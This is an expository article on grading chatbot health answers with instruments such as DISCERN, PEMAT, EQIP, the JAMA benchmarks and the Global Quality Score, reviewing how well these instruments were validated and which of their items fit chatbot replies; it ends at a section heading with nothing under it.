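# Grading chatbot health answers with instruments built for patient information

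## What are health information rating instruments, and why are chatbot answers graded with them?

A health information rating instrument is a fixed set of items that people use to judge the quality of a text about health. A rater reads the text, answers each item, such as whether the text mentions side effects or names its sources, and converts the answers into a score using the instrument's rules. The best-known instruments date from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s and were designed for leaflets, brochures and websites. Researchers now also use them to grade answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a typed question. A chatbot answer has no print date or human author and often names no sources, so an instrument designed for leaflets may not measure anything useful about it.

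### A typical study

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2026) followed what has become the usual procedure in *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury*. In July 2026, they asked four chatbots 25 questions about liver damage from immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that block the immune system's own restraints. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot, and Perplexity. The researchers used the public web pages with default settings and asked no follow-up questions. Some questions were about everyday hospital decisions, such as when a patient can restart the drug after liver toxicity. Others were about research on gut bacteria, such as whether probiotics can prevent the injury.

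Two medically trained reviewers then scored all 100 answers independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced which. They had practised on a random tenth of the sample first. Where they disagreed they talked it over, and a third, senior reviewer settled whatever remained. They used four instruments, DISCERN, EQIP, the JAMA benchmarks and the Global Quality Score (GQS), which together come to 41 items per answer, or about 4,100 judgements for each reviewer. The median scores came out like this:

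| Instrument (range) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN (16–80) | 38 | 38 | 43 | 43 |
| EQIP (0–100) | 55 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| JAMA benchmarks (0–4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GQS (1–5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Copilot and Perplexity did better on three of the four instruments, and the GQS showed no difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the higher JAMA scores may reflect how some products display citations rather than greater medical competence. They also state that all four instruments were meant for consumer information, whereas most of the study's questions were ones a clinician would ask, and that none directly measures factual accuracy. The scores therefore don't show whether any chatbot gave correct advice about restarting the drug.

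### What the instruments contain

**DISCERN** came out of a British project of the late 1990s, with a journal article following in 1999. Its purpose was fairly narrow: to help patients and information providers judge written information about treatment choices. Charnock (1998), in *The DISCERN Handbook*, sets out 15 questions plus an overall rating, in three sections:

- Questions 1 to 8 cover whether a reader can trust the publication. Are its aims clear, and does it achieve them? Is it relevant and balanced? Does it give its sources and their dates, point to further help, and admit uncertainty?
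- Questions 9 to 15 cover the treatments: how each one works, its benefits and risks, what happens without treatment, the effect on quality of life, whether there are alternatives, and whether the text helps a patient share in the decision.
- Question 16 is the rater's overall judgement of quality, made after answering the rest.

Raters mark each DISCERN question from 1 (a definite no) to 5 (a definite yes), with 2 to 4 for partial fulfilment. The marks mostly depend on whether the required information is present. To earn a 5 on risks, a leaflet needs to mention a risk for each treatment it describes, but the rater does not consider the size of the risk or check whether the list is complete. A 5 on sources requires references beside the main claims and a list at the end that a reader can match to them, but the rater does not look the references up. Charnock says that DISCERN cannot establish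 accuracy, because that would mean checking the text against other sources.

The handbook doesn't define quality bands for total scores, but researchers add up the 16 marks and sort the totals into bands. Zhang, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Cancer Patient Education*, acknowledge that no agreed cut-offs exist and use a set from earlier papers, in which 39 to 50 is "fair". *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools* uses a different set, in which "fair" starts at 42, so a total of 40 would be rated "poor" instead of "fair".

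**PEMAT**, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, assesses whether people can understand a text and act on it, which DISCERN largely leaves out. It comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines a text as understandable when people of diverse backgrounds and levels of health literacy can process and explain its key messages, and as actionable when the same people can identify what they can do. The version for printable material has 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability.

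Each item in *Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for Printable Materials*, by Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, is a statement about the material, such as that it makes its purpose completely evident or that it breaks an action down into manageable steps. The rater enters 1 for agree, 0 for disagree, or "not applicable" where the form allows it. Understandability and actionability are scored separately, each as the percentage of applicable items marked "agree". A text that satisfies 12 of 16 applicable understandability items, for example, scores 75% for understandability.

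Raters have to read the material as a patient new to the subject would. AHRQ tells them to set aside what they already know and rate only what is in the material. A doctor who spots a wrong dose therefore has no item for marking the text down. The omission is deliberate, and AHRQ warns that a very understandable text can still be inaccurate.

**EQIP** (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) appeared in 2004 as an alternative to DISCERN. Its developers worked with information from children's hospitals. *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German* (McCool, Wahl and colleagues, 2015) compared the two instruments and found considerable overlap, with both including items on aims, dates, benefits, risks and alternatives. The main difference is that seven of EQIP's 20 items concern language and presentation, such as sentence length, tone and layout. Some items are better suited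 to paper than to websites, such as the one that looks for a named space for the reader's notes. In *Quality of Web-Based Sickle Cell Disease Resources for Health Care Transition*, the 67 websites met that item and the one on whether patients or families had helped produce the material least often.

In the usual EQIP scoring, "yes" earns 1 point, "partly" half a point and "no" nothing. The rater leaves out items that do not apply and converts the score on the rest to a percentage. Materials scoring above 75 count as well written, and those scoring 25 or below as severely flawed. Sun and colleagues instead allowed only "yes" and "no" and always divided by 20. *Written patient information materials used in general practices* describes a longer EQIP with 18 items on content, 6 on identifying details such as funding and publisher, and 12 on structure.

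**The JAMA benchmarks** go back to an editorial in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, about the early web: Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997), in *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*. There are four of them, and *High tibial osteotomy*, a review of websites about a knee operation, has them in their usual form:

- authorship: the page names its authors, with their affiliations and credentials
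- attribution: it gives references and sources for its content
- disclosure: it states who owns the site, who pays for it and any conflicts of interest
- currency: it shows when the content went up and when anyone updated it

Each benchmark met earns one point, for a total score of 0 to 4. The benchmarks measure only transparency, so a page full of errors could score 4 if it was signed, dated and referenced and included a funding statement.

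**The Global Quality Score** is a single rating from 1 to 5. Gastroenterology researchers introduced it in 2007 to grade 50 websites about Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The wording varies a little between papers. In *Informational Quality of YouTube Content on Partial Meniscectomy Remains Inadequate*, a 1 means poor quality and unlikely to be of use to patients, a 3 means that the text is somewhat useful but important topics are missing, and a 5 means excellent quality and flow. The scale has no sub-items, so two raters can give the same score for different reasons.

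Most studies add readability formulas, which need no rater. Most of these formulas convert the average length of sentences and words (in syllables or letters) into the US school grade a reader would need. The Flesch Reading Ease score uses the same kind of counts, but a higher score means easier text. The common target for patient material is sixth grade. In the liver study, which used six formulas, every chatbot's median Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level was about 16, which corresponds to the end of a university degree. AHRQ recommends using a formula alongside PEMAT but not in place of it, because formulas ignore much of what makes a text easy or hard to follow.

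### Why researchers reuse them

Researchers tend to justify their choice of instrument in a sentence or two, most often by saying that it is well known. *Rotator Cuff Surgery and Artificial Intelligence* describes DISCERN as validated and widely used, and *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, which deals with diabetes in pregnancy, calls DISCERN, EQIP, the GQS and the JAMA benchmarks "widely used tools". Such tools are indeed common. *Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube* reviews 54 studies and counts 48 uses of DISCERN (original or modified), 35 of the GQS, 18 of the JAMA benchmarks and 15 of PEMAT. Anyone who had graded websites or videos before chatbots appeared already had these instruments available, and journal referees presumably knew them too.

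There is also a reasonable argument against inventing new instruments. *The quality of health information on the internet*, a 2002 editorial in the *BMJ*, noted that reviewers had found 47 instruments for judging health websites in 1997 and another 51 four years later, and that none of the 51 had been validated. It suggested that researchers could usefully stop. Researchers kept developing them, and by 2015 McCool and colleagues put the number of instruments for patient information at more than 500. Using an existing instrument with published validation therefore seems sensible, although that validation was done on leaflets and websites and does not necessarily apply to chatbots.

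Cost is another reason to use these instruments. Charnock lets any organisation reproduce DISCERN without asking permission, provided that it follows the handbook's instructions and sends back an evaluation form. Tufts Medicine's *Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool* page lists PEMAT as free. The GQS and the JAMA benchmarks are short enough to set out in a few lines of a methods section. Labour may be cheap too. In the telesurgery study, three medical students did the rating, and the stated justification was earlier evidence that untrained people can use DISCERN effectively.

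The best reason to grade chatbot answers with these instruments is probably that it lets researchers compare results. *Artificial intelligence as a source of psychotherapy-related psychoeducation* states that it used EQIP partly because earlier studies had applied it to text from language models. A shared scale also allows a comparison between a chatbot and a web search, which is the choice many patients face. *Readability, Reliability, and Quality Analysis of Internet-Based Patient Education Materials* makes this comparison for Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear. The 31 web pages averaged 38.5 on DISCERN, against 35.0 for Gemini and 27.5 for ChatGPT. Three outputs per chatbot are thin evidence about the chatbots, but the comparison would not have been possible with an instrument written solely for AI answers.

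Using one instrument for every question can mean applying it to questions it wasn't designed for, though. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, a paper on postpartum depression, uses DISCERN, which was designed for treatment information, to score answers to all 20 of its questions, including broad ones about symptoms and risk factors. The paper justifies this partly by noting that many answers touched on treatment anyway, and partly by arguing that using one instrument throughout makes the models comparable. It advises readers to treat the scores as comparisons within the study, not as firm measures of treatment information.

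### How common the combination has become

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 30 studies published before January 2026 in which language models wrote new material for patients. All 22 records on quality came from DISCERN or a modified version of it, and all 18 records on usability came from PEMAT. Only readability was measured with a wide variety of tools, 12 in all.

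The four instruments used in the liver study now seem to be a standard set for grading answers to patients' questions. The studies of oral cancer, diabetes in pregnancy and postpartum depression use the same four. So does *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, which notes that the JAMA benchmarks are only a rough proxy for chatbot text. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* uses the set to grade answers about a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure, *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* to grade answers to parents' questions before a child's operation, and *The information challenge in public health crises* to grade answers about asthma attacks triggered by thunderstorms. Some researchers add direct ratings of safety, as in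 *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* and *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*.

Chatbots can get similar scores on unrelated medical topics. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* concerns a tight foreskin, which has little to do with cancer drugs. Its median DISCERN scores were 39 for ChatGPT and Gemini, 43 for Perplexity and 45 for Copilot, and its JAMA medians were 0, 0, 1 and 1, the same split as in the liver study. One explanation is that the scores partly reflect fixed features of each product, such as whether it shows links, whatever the subject. But the pattern is not universal. In the diabetic retinopathy study, DISCERN medians ranged from 52.4 to 60.2, well above those in the other two studies.

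### Reliability, construct validity and scoring drift

Whether all this reuse is sound depends on three properties of a score.

*Reliability* is the extent to which a tool gives the same result on repeated use under the same conditions, in the definition that McCool and colleagues use. The kind that matters most here is inter-rater reliability, meaning how consistently different raters score the same texts. If one doctor gives an answer 4 for balance and another gives it 2, inter-rater reliability on that item is poor. (DISCERN's first section is also about "reliability", but there the word means the trustworthiness of the publication.)

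*Construct validity* is evidence that a score measures the quality it is named after. For PEMAT, AHRQ describes this as whether the tool was "in fact measuring understandability and actionability". If patients could explain texts that scored 90% for understandability no better than texts that scored 40%, the score would lack construct validity. A reliable score can still lack construct validity. For example, two raters who only counted the words in each answer would agree perfectly but learn almost nothing about its quality.

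*Scoring drift* is a change in scores caused by the raters, the version of the instrument or the procedure rather than by the quality of the answers. For example, an answer might receive ten "yes", four "partly" and two "no" marks on EQIP, with four items not applicable. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues used, it scores 12 out of 16, or 75%. Under the yes-or-no rule of Sun and colleagues, a rater who counts every "partly" and "not applicable" as a "no" would give the same answer 10 out of 20, or 50%, which lowers its rating from "good" to "poor". ChatGPT's typical EQIP score was 70 in the oral cancer study and 55 in the liver study, but the two teams tested different versions of ChatGPT on different questions, so readers cannot tell from the published scores how much of that gap is drift.

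## How well were the instruments validated on leaflets and websites?

Papers on chatbots often call an instrument "validated" without saying what was tested. *Large language models and child mortality*, for example, describes DISCERN as a validated tool that helps to determine whether a text contains inaccuracies, although the DISCERN handbook rules out that use. "Validated" can mean that raters agreed with one another, or that experts or users thought the items looked sensible (face validity) and covered the subject properly (content validity). Much less often, it means that developers compared the scores with something outside the instrument, such as what readers understood, as construct validity requires. PEMAT's developers ran a test of this kind with members of the public, which they describe as the first for an instrument of this type, and one of PEMAT's two scales mostly failed.

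### DISCERN

A panel of experts in consumer health information drew up the first DISCERN criteria from a random sample of materials on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, three conditions for which the strength of the medical evidence varied. The panel tried a draft on new material about the same conditions and then rewrote it. *DISCERN* (1999) reports the wider test that followed, in which 15 information providers and 13 members of self-help groups rated a random sample of leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations.

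The article reports agreement on the overall quality rating as a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Raters | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Information providers | 0.40 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Self-help group members | 0.23 | 0.19–0.27 |

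The labels for these figures depend on the scale used. On the scale PEMAT's developers adopted, 0.53 is "moderate" and both 0.40 and 0.23 are "fair". McCool and colleagues used another common scale, on which anything up to 0.40 is "poor".

Patients' representatives were the least consistent raters, and patients are half of DISCERN's intended audience. According to the instrument's official page at the University of Oxford, readers can use it without specialist knowledge. The 1999 results suggest that such readers can fill it in, but that two of them will often rate the same leaflet differently. Agreement was higher among people who had used the instrument before or who knew the field professionally, and the developers expected training to help patients. These findings weaken the telesurgery study's case for using medical students as raters.

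The developers' conclusion that DISCERN is "reliable and valid" also rests on an eight-item questionnaire that participants completed during the final test. Their answers indicated good face and content validity. But these answers were opinions about the instrument, so they could not show whether patients given a high-scoring leaflet understand their options better than patients given a low-scoring one.

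The kappas in the table are for question 16 alone, the rater's overall judgement, whereas chatbot studies usually report the sum of all 16 marks. The main follow-up study, *Evaluating the reliability of DISCERN* (Rees, Ford and Sheard, 2002), also gives kappa only for the overall rating. Two people independently rated 31 leaflets on treatments for prostate cancer, and their kappa was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.82. Rees, Ford and Sheard concluded that DISCERN could reliably separate good leaflets on the disease from bad ones. Their kappa is higher than that of any of the 1999 groups, but it comes from a single pair of raters and a single disease.

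McCool and colleagues tested the DISCERN total on 20 eczema brochures, picked at random from those they had collected at medical practices and pharmacies in Regensburg, Germany. Two raters scored the brochures after a thorough briefing. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the total was 0.81, which means that differences between brochures accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in scores. With so few brochures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.93.

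The average kappa across the 16 questions was 0.59, but it varied widely between questions. The raters agreed closely on whether a brochure pointed to further support (0.90) and had clear aims (0.89). They agreed much less on whether it described the benefits of treatment (0.34) or the effect on quality of life (0.14). Kappa was 0 for the question about what happens without treatment, even though the raters agreed. None of the 20 brochures covered this, so both raters gave them all low scores, and kappa cannot measure agreement when the scores do not vary.

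### PEMAT

PEMAT had the most thorough development of the five instruments, and its developers openly reported what went wrong. They gathered 64 possible items from 41 existing instruments and guides and cut these to 36, which nine experts reviewed for relevance. They then ran four rounds of reliability testing.

In the first round, eight raters scored 16 materials in English and Spanish on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreement was low. The developers dropped the Spanish materials and reduced the scale to two points, "agree" and "disagree". Reliability was still low when 12 raters scored 12 new materials, so the developers wrote a user's guide. Two raters then used the guide to score 46 materials on 33 topics. Before the final round, the raters practised on four materials and discussed their disagreements.

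By the end of testing, the two raters gave the same answer 82% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.57. The developers also report an average of 0.74 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic meant for cases where kappa is low even though raters often agree. The two statistics differed widely on the item about whether a text uses the active voice, where the raters agreed on 88% of materials but kappa was 0.40 and AC1 was 0.85. A paper can therefore describe PEMAT's reliability as moderate or strong, depending on which statistic it quotes.

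Both averages probably overstate the instrument's reliability a little. The developers dropped items with a kappa below 0.40, then calculated the final figures for the remaining items from the same round of ratings. They kept one item below the cutoff, on whether the material clearly identifies at least one action (0.35), because they thought it was too important theoretically to drop. The raters were also more experienced than the word "untrained" suggests. None had taken a course in PEMAT, but all worked for organisations on the project team and had research or clinical experience.

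In the consumer test, the more revealing part of the study, the developers chose 12 materials, half printable and half audiovisual, about colonoscopy or asthma and inhalers. They recruited 47 American adults and gave each person one material on each topic. An interviewer then asked questions about the content and about what the person should do, and participants could look back at the material with no time limit. Participants also rated how easy the material was to understand or act on, from 1 to 10. If PEMAT worked as intended, people would do better with materials that scored high on PEMAT.

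| Result | Understandability: high-scoring | Understandability: low-scoring | Actionability: high-scoring | Actionability: low-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 76% | 75% | 76% | 63% |
| Average ease rating (1–10) | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

The PEMAT did work for actionability. People who saw materials with clear actions were better at identifying what to do, and the correlation between PEMAT score and comprehension was 0.87. The evidence is weaker for text alone, which is what matters for chatbots. Among printable materials, the gap in comprehension was similar (74% against 63%) but could have been due to chance, and the ease ratings were almost the same.

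Comprehension was practically the same for materials with high and low understandability scores, and the correlation was only 0.12. The only favourable result was for asthma, where people found the high-scoring materials easier than the low-scoring ones (8.6 against 6.9). For colonoscopy, people rated the low-scoring materials slightly higher, though that difference could easily be chance.

The developers offer reasonable explanations. They tried to recruit people with limited health literacy, but every participant scored as adequate on the test they used, so perhaps these readers could find the answers in a badly written leaflet when others could not. People may also give up sooner when they are not being interviewed. Several materials scored close to the line dividing the two groups, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. A larger study with weaker readers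 might have produced better results for PEMAT.

They also point to indirect evidence. Across 41 materials, understandability scores correlated negatively (−0.61) with reading grade, an established measure of difficulty. In the consumer test, however, reading grade was also a weak predictor of comprehension (−0.14), though it was strongly related to how easy people said the material was (−0.72). PEMAT's understandability score may therefore reflect how hard a text feels, which matters to patients, but the study gives little reason to think that it predicts comprehension.

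The team chose the 70% threshold to sort materials for the consumer test. They state that it had no empirical basis and leave finding a proper threshold to future work. In that test, they found no difference in comprehension between texts that scored above and below 70% for understandability. A researcher who reports that a chatbot "passed" PEMAT with 72% is therefore relying on a number picked for convenience.

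### EQIP

EQIP's developers compared it with DISCERN in 2004 and found a rank correlation of 0.56, so leaflets ranked in a broadly similar order on both instruments, with plenty of exceptions. The correlation is about as high as one would expect given how far their items overlap. It is modest support for EQIP, because agreement with DISCERN is good evidence only if DISCERN is itself valid. The original study reported an average kappa between raters of 0.60, although McCool and colleagues quote it as 0.55.

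When McCool's team applied EQIP to the German brochures, average kappa fell to 0.46 and the ICC for the total score was 0.72 (confidence interval 0.34 to 0.89). Kappa was zero or below for four of the 20 items, which covered medical jargon, tone, the order of information and whether the text described its purpose. The raters agreed almost perfectly on whether there was a space for notes (0.92) and a publication date (0.89). McCool and colleagues suggest that their two raters, one with a medical background and one from public health, may have had different ideas of what counts as jargon. They also say that their study showed a strong correlation between the German EQIP and DISCERN, but the correlations in their results are between the two raters on each instrument, so they measure each instrument's reliability.

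The longer version of EQIP has the best agreement figures of any instrument here. In *Measuring quality of patient information documents with an expanded EQIP scale*, Chopard, Charvet-Berard and Perneger (2008) added 16 items to the original 20 and tested the expanded scale on 73 leaflets about medical procedures from a university hospital. They used the first 25 leaflets to settle the rules for each item. Two assessors then rated the other 48 independently, with an average kappa of 0.84 and an ICC of 0.95 for the total score. The leaflets scored poorly, averaging 44 out of 100. Only 7% gave figures for risks, and none cited evidence.

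Chopard's assessors used a third of the sample to work out how to apply the items, which probably explains much of their agreement. Bernstam, Sagaram and colleagues (2005), in *Usability of quality measures for online health information*, saw this effect directly. Two raters applied 22 widely cited criteria to 42 websites on complementary medicine and agreed poorly on eight of them. The researchers then wrote a working definition for each criterion, reduced the number of possible answers and specified where on the site to look. After that, 18 of the 22 criteria were reliable. A team that downloads the 36 EQIP items won't have the understanding of them that Chopard's assessors developed over 25 leaflets, so its own raters may not reach 0.84.

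### The Global Quality Score and the JAMA benchmarks

Neither of the two shortest instruments initially had a validation study. The researchers who introduced the GQS in 2007 took the top 50 search results on inflammatory bowel disease, excluded 16 and rated the other 34 with several tools, including the GQS. They described it as a scale "developed for this study".

Yeung (2025), in *Evaluation of Content Quality of Online Health Information by Global Quality Score*, reviewed 411 later papers that used the score. Nearly 88% rated only YouTube videos, which the GQS was not designed for. Only 24 mentioned validity, of which 12 called the GQS validated and 12 said it was not. Six of the 12 that called it validated cited the 2007 paper as support, but that paper does not mention validation of the GQS. It does describe another of its tools as validated, the Quality Evaluation Instrument, which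 is a long checklist specific to bowel disease.

Some evidence supports the score. The lead researcher told Yeung that the team went through several versions and settled the wording after pretesting. In the 2007 study, GQS ratings correlated at 0.81 with the bowel disease checklist, and a 2010 study found a correlation of 0.88 with DISCERN. So a quick overall impression can rank websites much as a longer instrument does. These correlations would be less impressive if the same people had filled in both forms, since a rater who liked a website would tend to rate it highly on both. They also provide little evidence that a 4 from one team means the same as a 4 from another.

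The JAMA benchmarks have even less evidence behind them. They come from a two-page editorial by Silberg and colleagues, which the AMA, its publisher, describes as having "proposed" a set of standards. That description seems accurate. Yeung counts the benchmarks among the unvalidated tools and quotes the editorial's warning that they are "no guarantee of quality". *Measuring quality and impact of the world wide web*, a commentary in the *BMJ*, made the same point about the four criteria. It argued that most doctors would recommend a site only if its content seemed good enough, and that checking for authors, sponsors, sources and dates does not establish whether it is.

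Later researchers tested whether such criteria could identify inaccurate websites, and the first results were encouraging. In *Quality and accuracy of breast cancer information on the World Wide Web* (2001), Meric, Bernstam and colleagues checked 184 sites for authorship, date of update, references and disclosure, which are essentially the four benchmarks. They found inaccurate medical information on 10% of the sites that met fewer than three criteria and on 2% of those that met three or four. None of the 16 sites that met all four contained any.

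The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The percentages in the paper imply about a dozen inaccurate sites in total, so 16 sites chosen at random would include only about one, and finding none would not be surprising. Commercial sites also had more errors than the others (13%, against 3% for universities, medical centres and government, and none for non-profit organisations), so ownership may explain part of the pattern.

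*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) describes a larger test with a wider set of 15 criteria. Two clinicians checked the accuracy of 343 web pages about breast cancer and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them. No criterion, alone or combined with others, reliably identified the inaccurate pages. The number of criteria a page met accounted for less than 2% of the variation in whether it contained errors. Subject matter was a much better predictor, with the odds of an error about 16 times higher on pages that discussed complementary and alternative medicine. With only 18 inaccurate pages, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but its results don't support treating a high transparency score as a sign of accuracy.

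### Website ratings and expert judgement

Poor validation was normal in the early years of the web. Alejandro Jadad and Anna Gagliardi reviewed the badges and awards that websites displayed as marks of quality, to find out how organisations decided which sites deserved them. Their first review, published in 1998, found 47 of these rating instruments. Fourteen came with a description of how they were developed, five with instructions for use, and none with information on how well raters agreed or whether the ratings measured what they were supposed to.

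A follow-up review, *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information* (Gagliardi and Jadad, 2002), found that 11 of the new instruments came from organisations whose websites had already closed, and that 35 more had undisclosed criteria. The reviewers could assess the remaining five, but none had evidence of reliability or validity. Only six of the 14 instruments that had qualified for assessment in the first review still worked.

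Both reviews dealt with awards, so their findings can't be used to judge DISCERN, which had a published reliability study by 1999. But they do show how easily an untested rating could get onto medical websites. Gagliardi and Jadad also pointed out that quality has no gold standard, so there is no definitive way to check the scores of any instrument in this field. For their own assessments, they instead checked whether each instrument covered authorship, attribution and disclosure, three of the four JAMA benchmarks, because people could rate those objectively.

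Expert opinion is one possible substitute for a gold standard. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet* (Craigie, Loader and colleagues, 2002) tested how far experts agree, under conditions that should have favoured agreement. The raters were five doctors from one specialist unit, each with at least five years' experience of treating the same chronic illness, and they wrote the rating scales themselves. They graded 18 discussions from an online newsgroup for people with the illness, placing each reply in one of six categories that ran from "evidence based, excellent" through "personal opinion" to "false" and "possibly dangerous".

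The doctors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.243 for replies and 0.024, close to chance, for opening messages, which were mostly patients' questions. On the opening messages, one pair of doctors disagreed significantly more than chance would predict. Craigie and colleagues put less weight on the result for opening messages because the categories for questions were vaguer. They also note that ordinary kappa suits a ranked scale poorly, since it treats a disagreement between neighbouring categories as seriously as one between "excellent" and "dangerous". A statistic that accounts for the order of the categories showed fairly strong agreement on replies between some pairs of doctors and weak agreement between others.

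Craigie and colleagues also treated the doctors like items in a psychological test and measured the reliability of their combined rating. For the replies, it was 0.78 with five doctors. By the standard formula, it would rise to about 0.88 with ten and fall to 0.59 with two, the number of raters Sun and colleagues used for the liver study. Craigie and colleagues call the figure for two raters "very-worrying".

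## Which items still make sense when the text is a chatbot answer?

The validation studies used leaflets and websites, whose authors had decided what to cover before anyone read them. A chatbot's reply covers whatever the user asked about. That difference doesn't put the reply outside the instruments' formal scope. Charnock defines a publication as any written document that gives consumers information about treatment choices, and Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach (2013), in *The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User’s Guide*, count text printed from a web page as printable material. The difficulty lies in particular items. Those about content and wording mostly carry over, while those about a text's origins and physical form mostly do not:

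| Instrument | Carry over | Need reinterpretation | Fail or drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Questions 7–15, if the user asked about treatment | Questions 1–6 and 16 | Questions 9–15, if the user asked about something else |
| PEMAT | Items 2–7, 10, 12, 20–22 and 24 | Items 1, 8, 9, 11, 15, 23 and 26 | Items 16–19 and 25, in plain text |
| EQIP | Benefits, risks, alternatives, tone, sentence length | Aims, dates, layout | Space for notes, patient involvement, illustrations |
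| JAMA benchmarks | None | Attribution | Authorship, disclosure, currency |
| GQS | The single rating | None | None |

### Aims set by the user

DISCERN's Question 1 is whether the aims are clear. Charnock tells raters to look in the opening paragraphs for what the text covers, what it leaves out and who it is for. A descriptive title is not enough. The handbook's example of a text that scores 1 is a publication called *Treatments for epilepsy* that goes straight into describing the condition.

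Many chatbot replies go straight to the answer without stating their aims, because someone who has just asked how doctors treat epilepsy already knows what the reply is about. Under the DISCERN handbook's rules, such a reply still scores 1 on Question 1, on whether the aims are clear. The rater must then skip Question 2, on whether the text achieves those aims. This removes one of the most useful items, since Question 2 is the DISCERN item closest to measuring whether the reply answered the user's question.

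Skipping the question also affects the total, because researchers normally add up 16 marks and the handbook has no rule for filling a gap. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* scored every item for every reply. This keeps the totals comparable but breaks the skip rule whenever Question 1 gets a 1.

Raters could instead treat the user's question as the stated aim, and some seem to do this already. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, which concerns fasting with kidney disease, ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.4 on Question 1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.2. Averages that high would be hard to reach under the strict rule unless nearly every reply opened with a statement of its scope.

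This lenient reading seems right when the prompt is a full question, but it works less well for search terms. The phimosis researchers entered strings such as "phimosis cream" and "balanitis" exactly as Google Trends listed them, and there is no way to tell what a reply to "balanitis" was supposed to achieve. Another problem is that Charnock wanted stated aims partly so that readers would learn what a text leaves out, and they can't learn that from a user's question.

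Question 3, on relevance, has a related problem. In his examples, Charnock judges a text from the position of a particular reader, such as a pregnant woman who gives a leaflet on drugs for depression a 1 if it ignores pregnancy. A chatbot could do better than a leaflet because the user can mention the pregnancy. But researchers usually send a question with no personal details, so the item only tests whether the reply would suit an unspecified patient.

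### Sources, dates and balance

A reply without sources loses marks on three DISCERN questions. It scores 1 on Question 4 (sources). It cannot score high on Question 5 (dates), because Charnock asks for the dates of the sources as well as the date of publication. It also cannot score high on Question 6 (balance), because a text that names no sources, or relies on only one, gives no evidence that it draws on a range of research.

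Together with the rules on aims, this limits the total score. An otherwise perfect reply with no stated aim, sources or date gets 1 on each of Questions 1, 4 and 5, nothing for the skipped Question 2, at most 3 for balance, and 5 on each of the other eleven questions. Its total is at most 61, so it can't reach the phimosis researchers' "excellent" band, which starts at 63.

Low marks for chatbots on the questions about sources and dates don't show that those questions are unsuited to chatbots, because leaflets had the same trouble. Charnock warned in 1998 that few publications would do well on these questions, since references were not yet common practice.

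*Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* excluded Questions 4, 5 and 7 on the grounds that chatbots do not routinely provide references, and replaced the overall judgement with an average of the remaining 12 marks. Charnock lets raters leave out a question that makes no sense for a text, such as the one about no treatment in a publication on labour and birth, but she forbids using individual questions or sets of questions separately. Asking about sources still makes sense for a chatbot answer, because a patient worried about heart damage from chemotherapy has as much reason to want them from a chatbot as from a leaflet.

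The same objection applies to *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession*, which started from a six-item short form of DISCERN and removed the item on quality of life, partly because short chatbot replies seldom covered the subject. Patients may most need raters to keep the items that most texts fail.

Raters can also be too generous. Under the handbook, a reply that names no sources scores 1. In the kidney disease study, the two chatbots averaged 3.8 and 3.9 for sources and about 3 for dates, although the paper attributes the lower marks to a lack of explicit citations.

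Web search can change these marks even if the advice stays the same. A chatbot that searches the web can attach links to its reply, though products differ in how often they do. In *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools*, Gemini 2.5 gave sources in 16 of 19 replies and ChatGPT 4o in 4 of 19. A single list of links can raise the marks on four DISCERN questions. It supplies sources and perhaps their dates, removes the cap on the balance mark if it includes several sources, and counts as further reading under Question 7, because Charnock accepts a reference list there.

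How researchers prepare the text also affects the scores. In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, the researchers removed citation markers from the body of each reply to hide which chatbot had written it, but kept the reference list at the end. A 5 on sources requires both the markers and the list, so a reply that deserved a 5 as it appeared on the user's screen could earn at most a 4 from these raters.

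Charnock also separates the sources that an author used from those offered as further reading. In a leaflet, the headings usually show which are which. But a language model answering from its training can add a reference that had no part in producing the answer, or one that does not exist. Search makes the link between source and answer more plausible but does not guarantee it. In *Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, a study of a rare bone disorder, Ying, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that a visible citation does not establish that the source is authoritative, current or correctly linked to a claim. For chatbots, then, Question 4 mainly records whether the product displays links.

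### Treatment questions about things other than treatment

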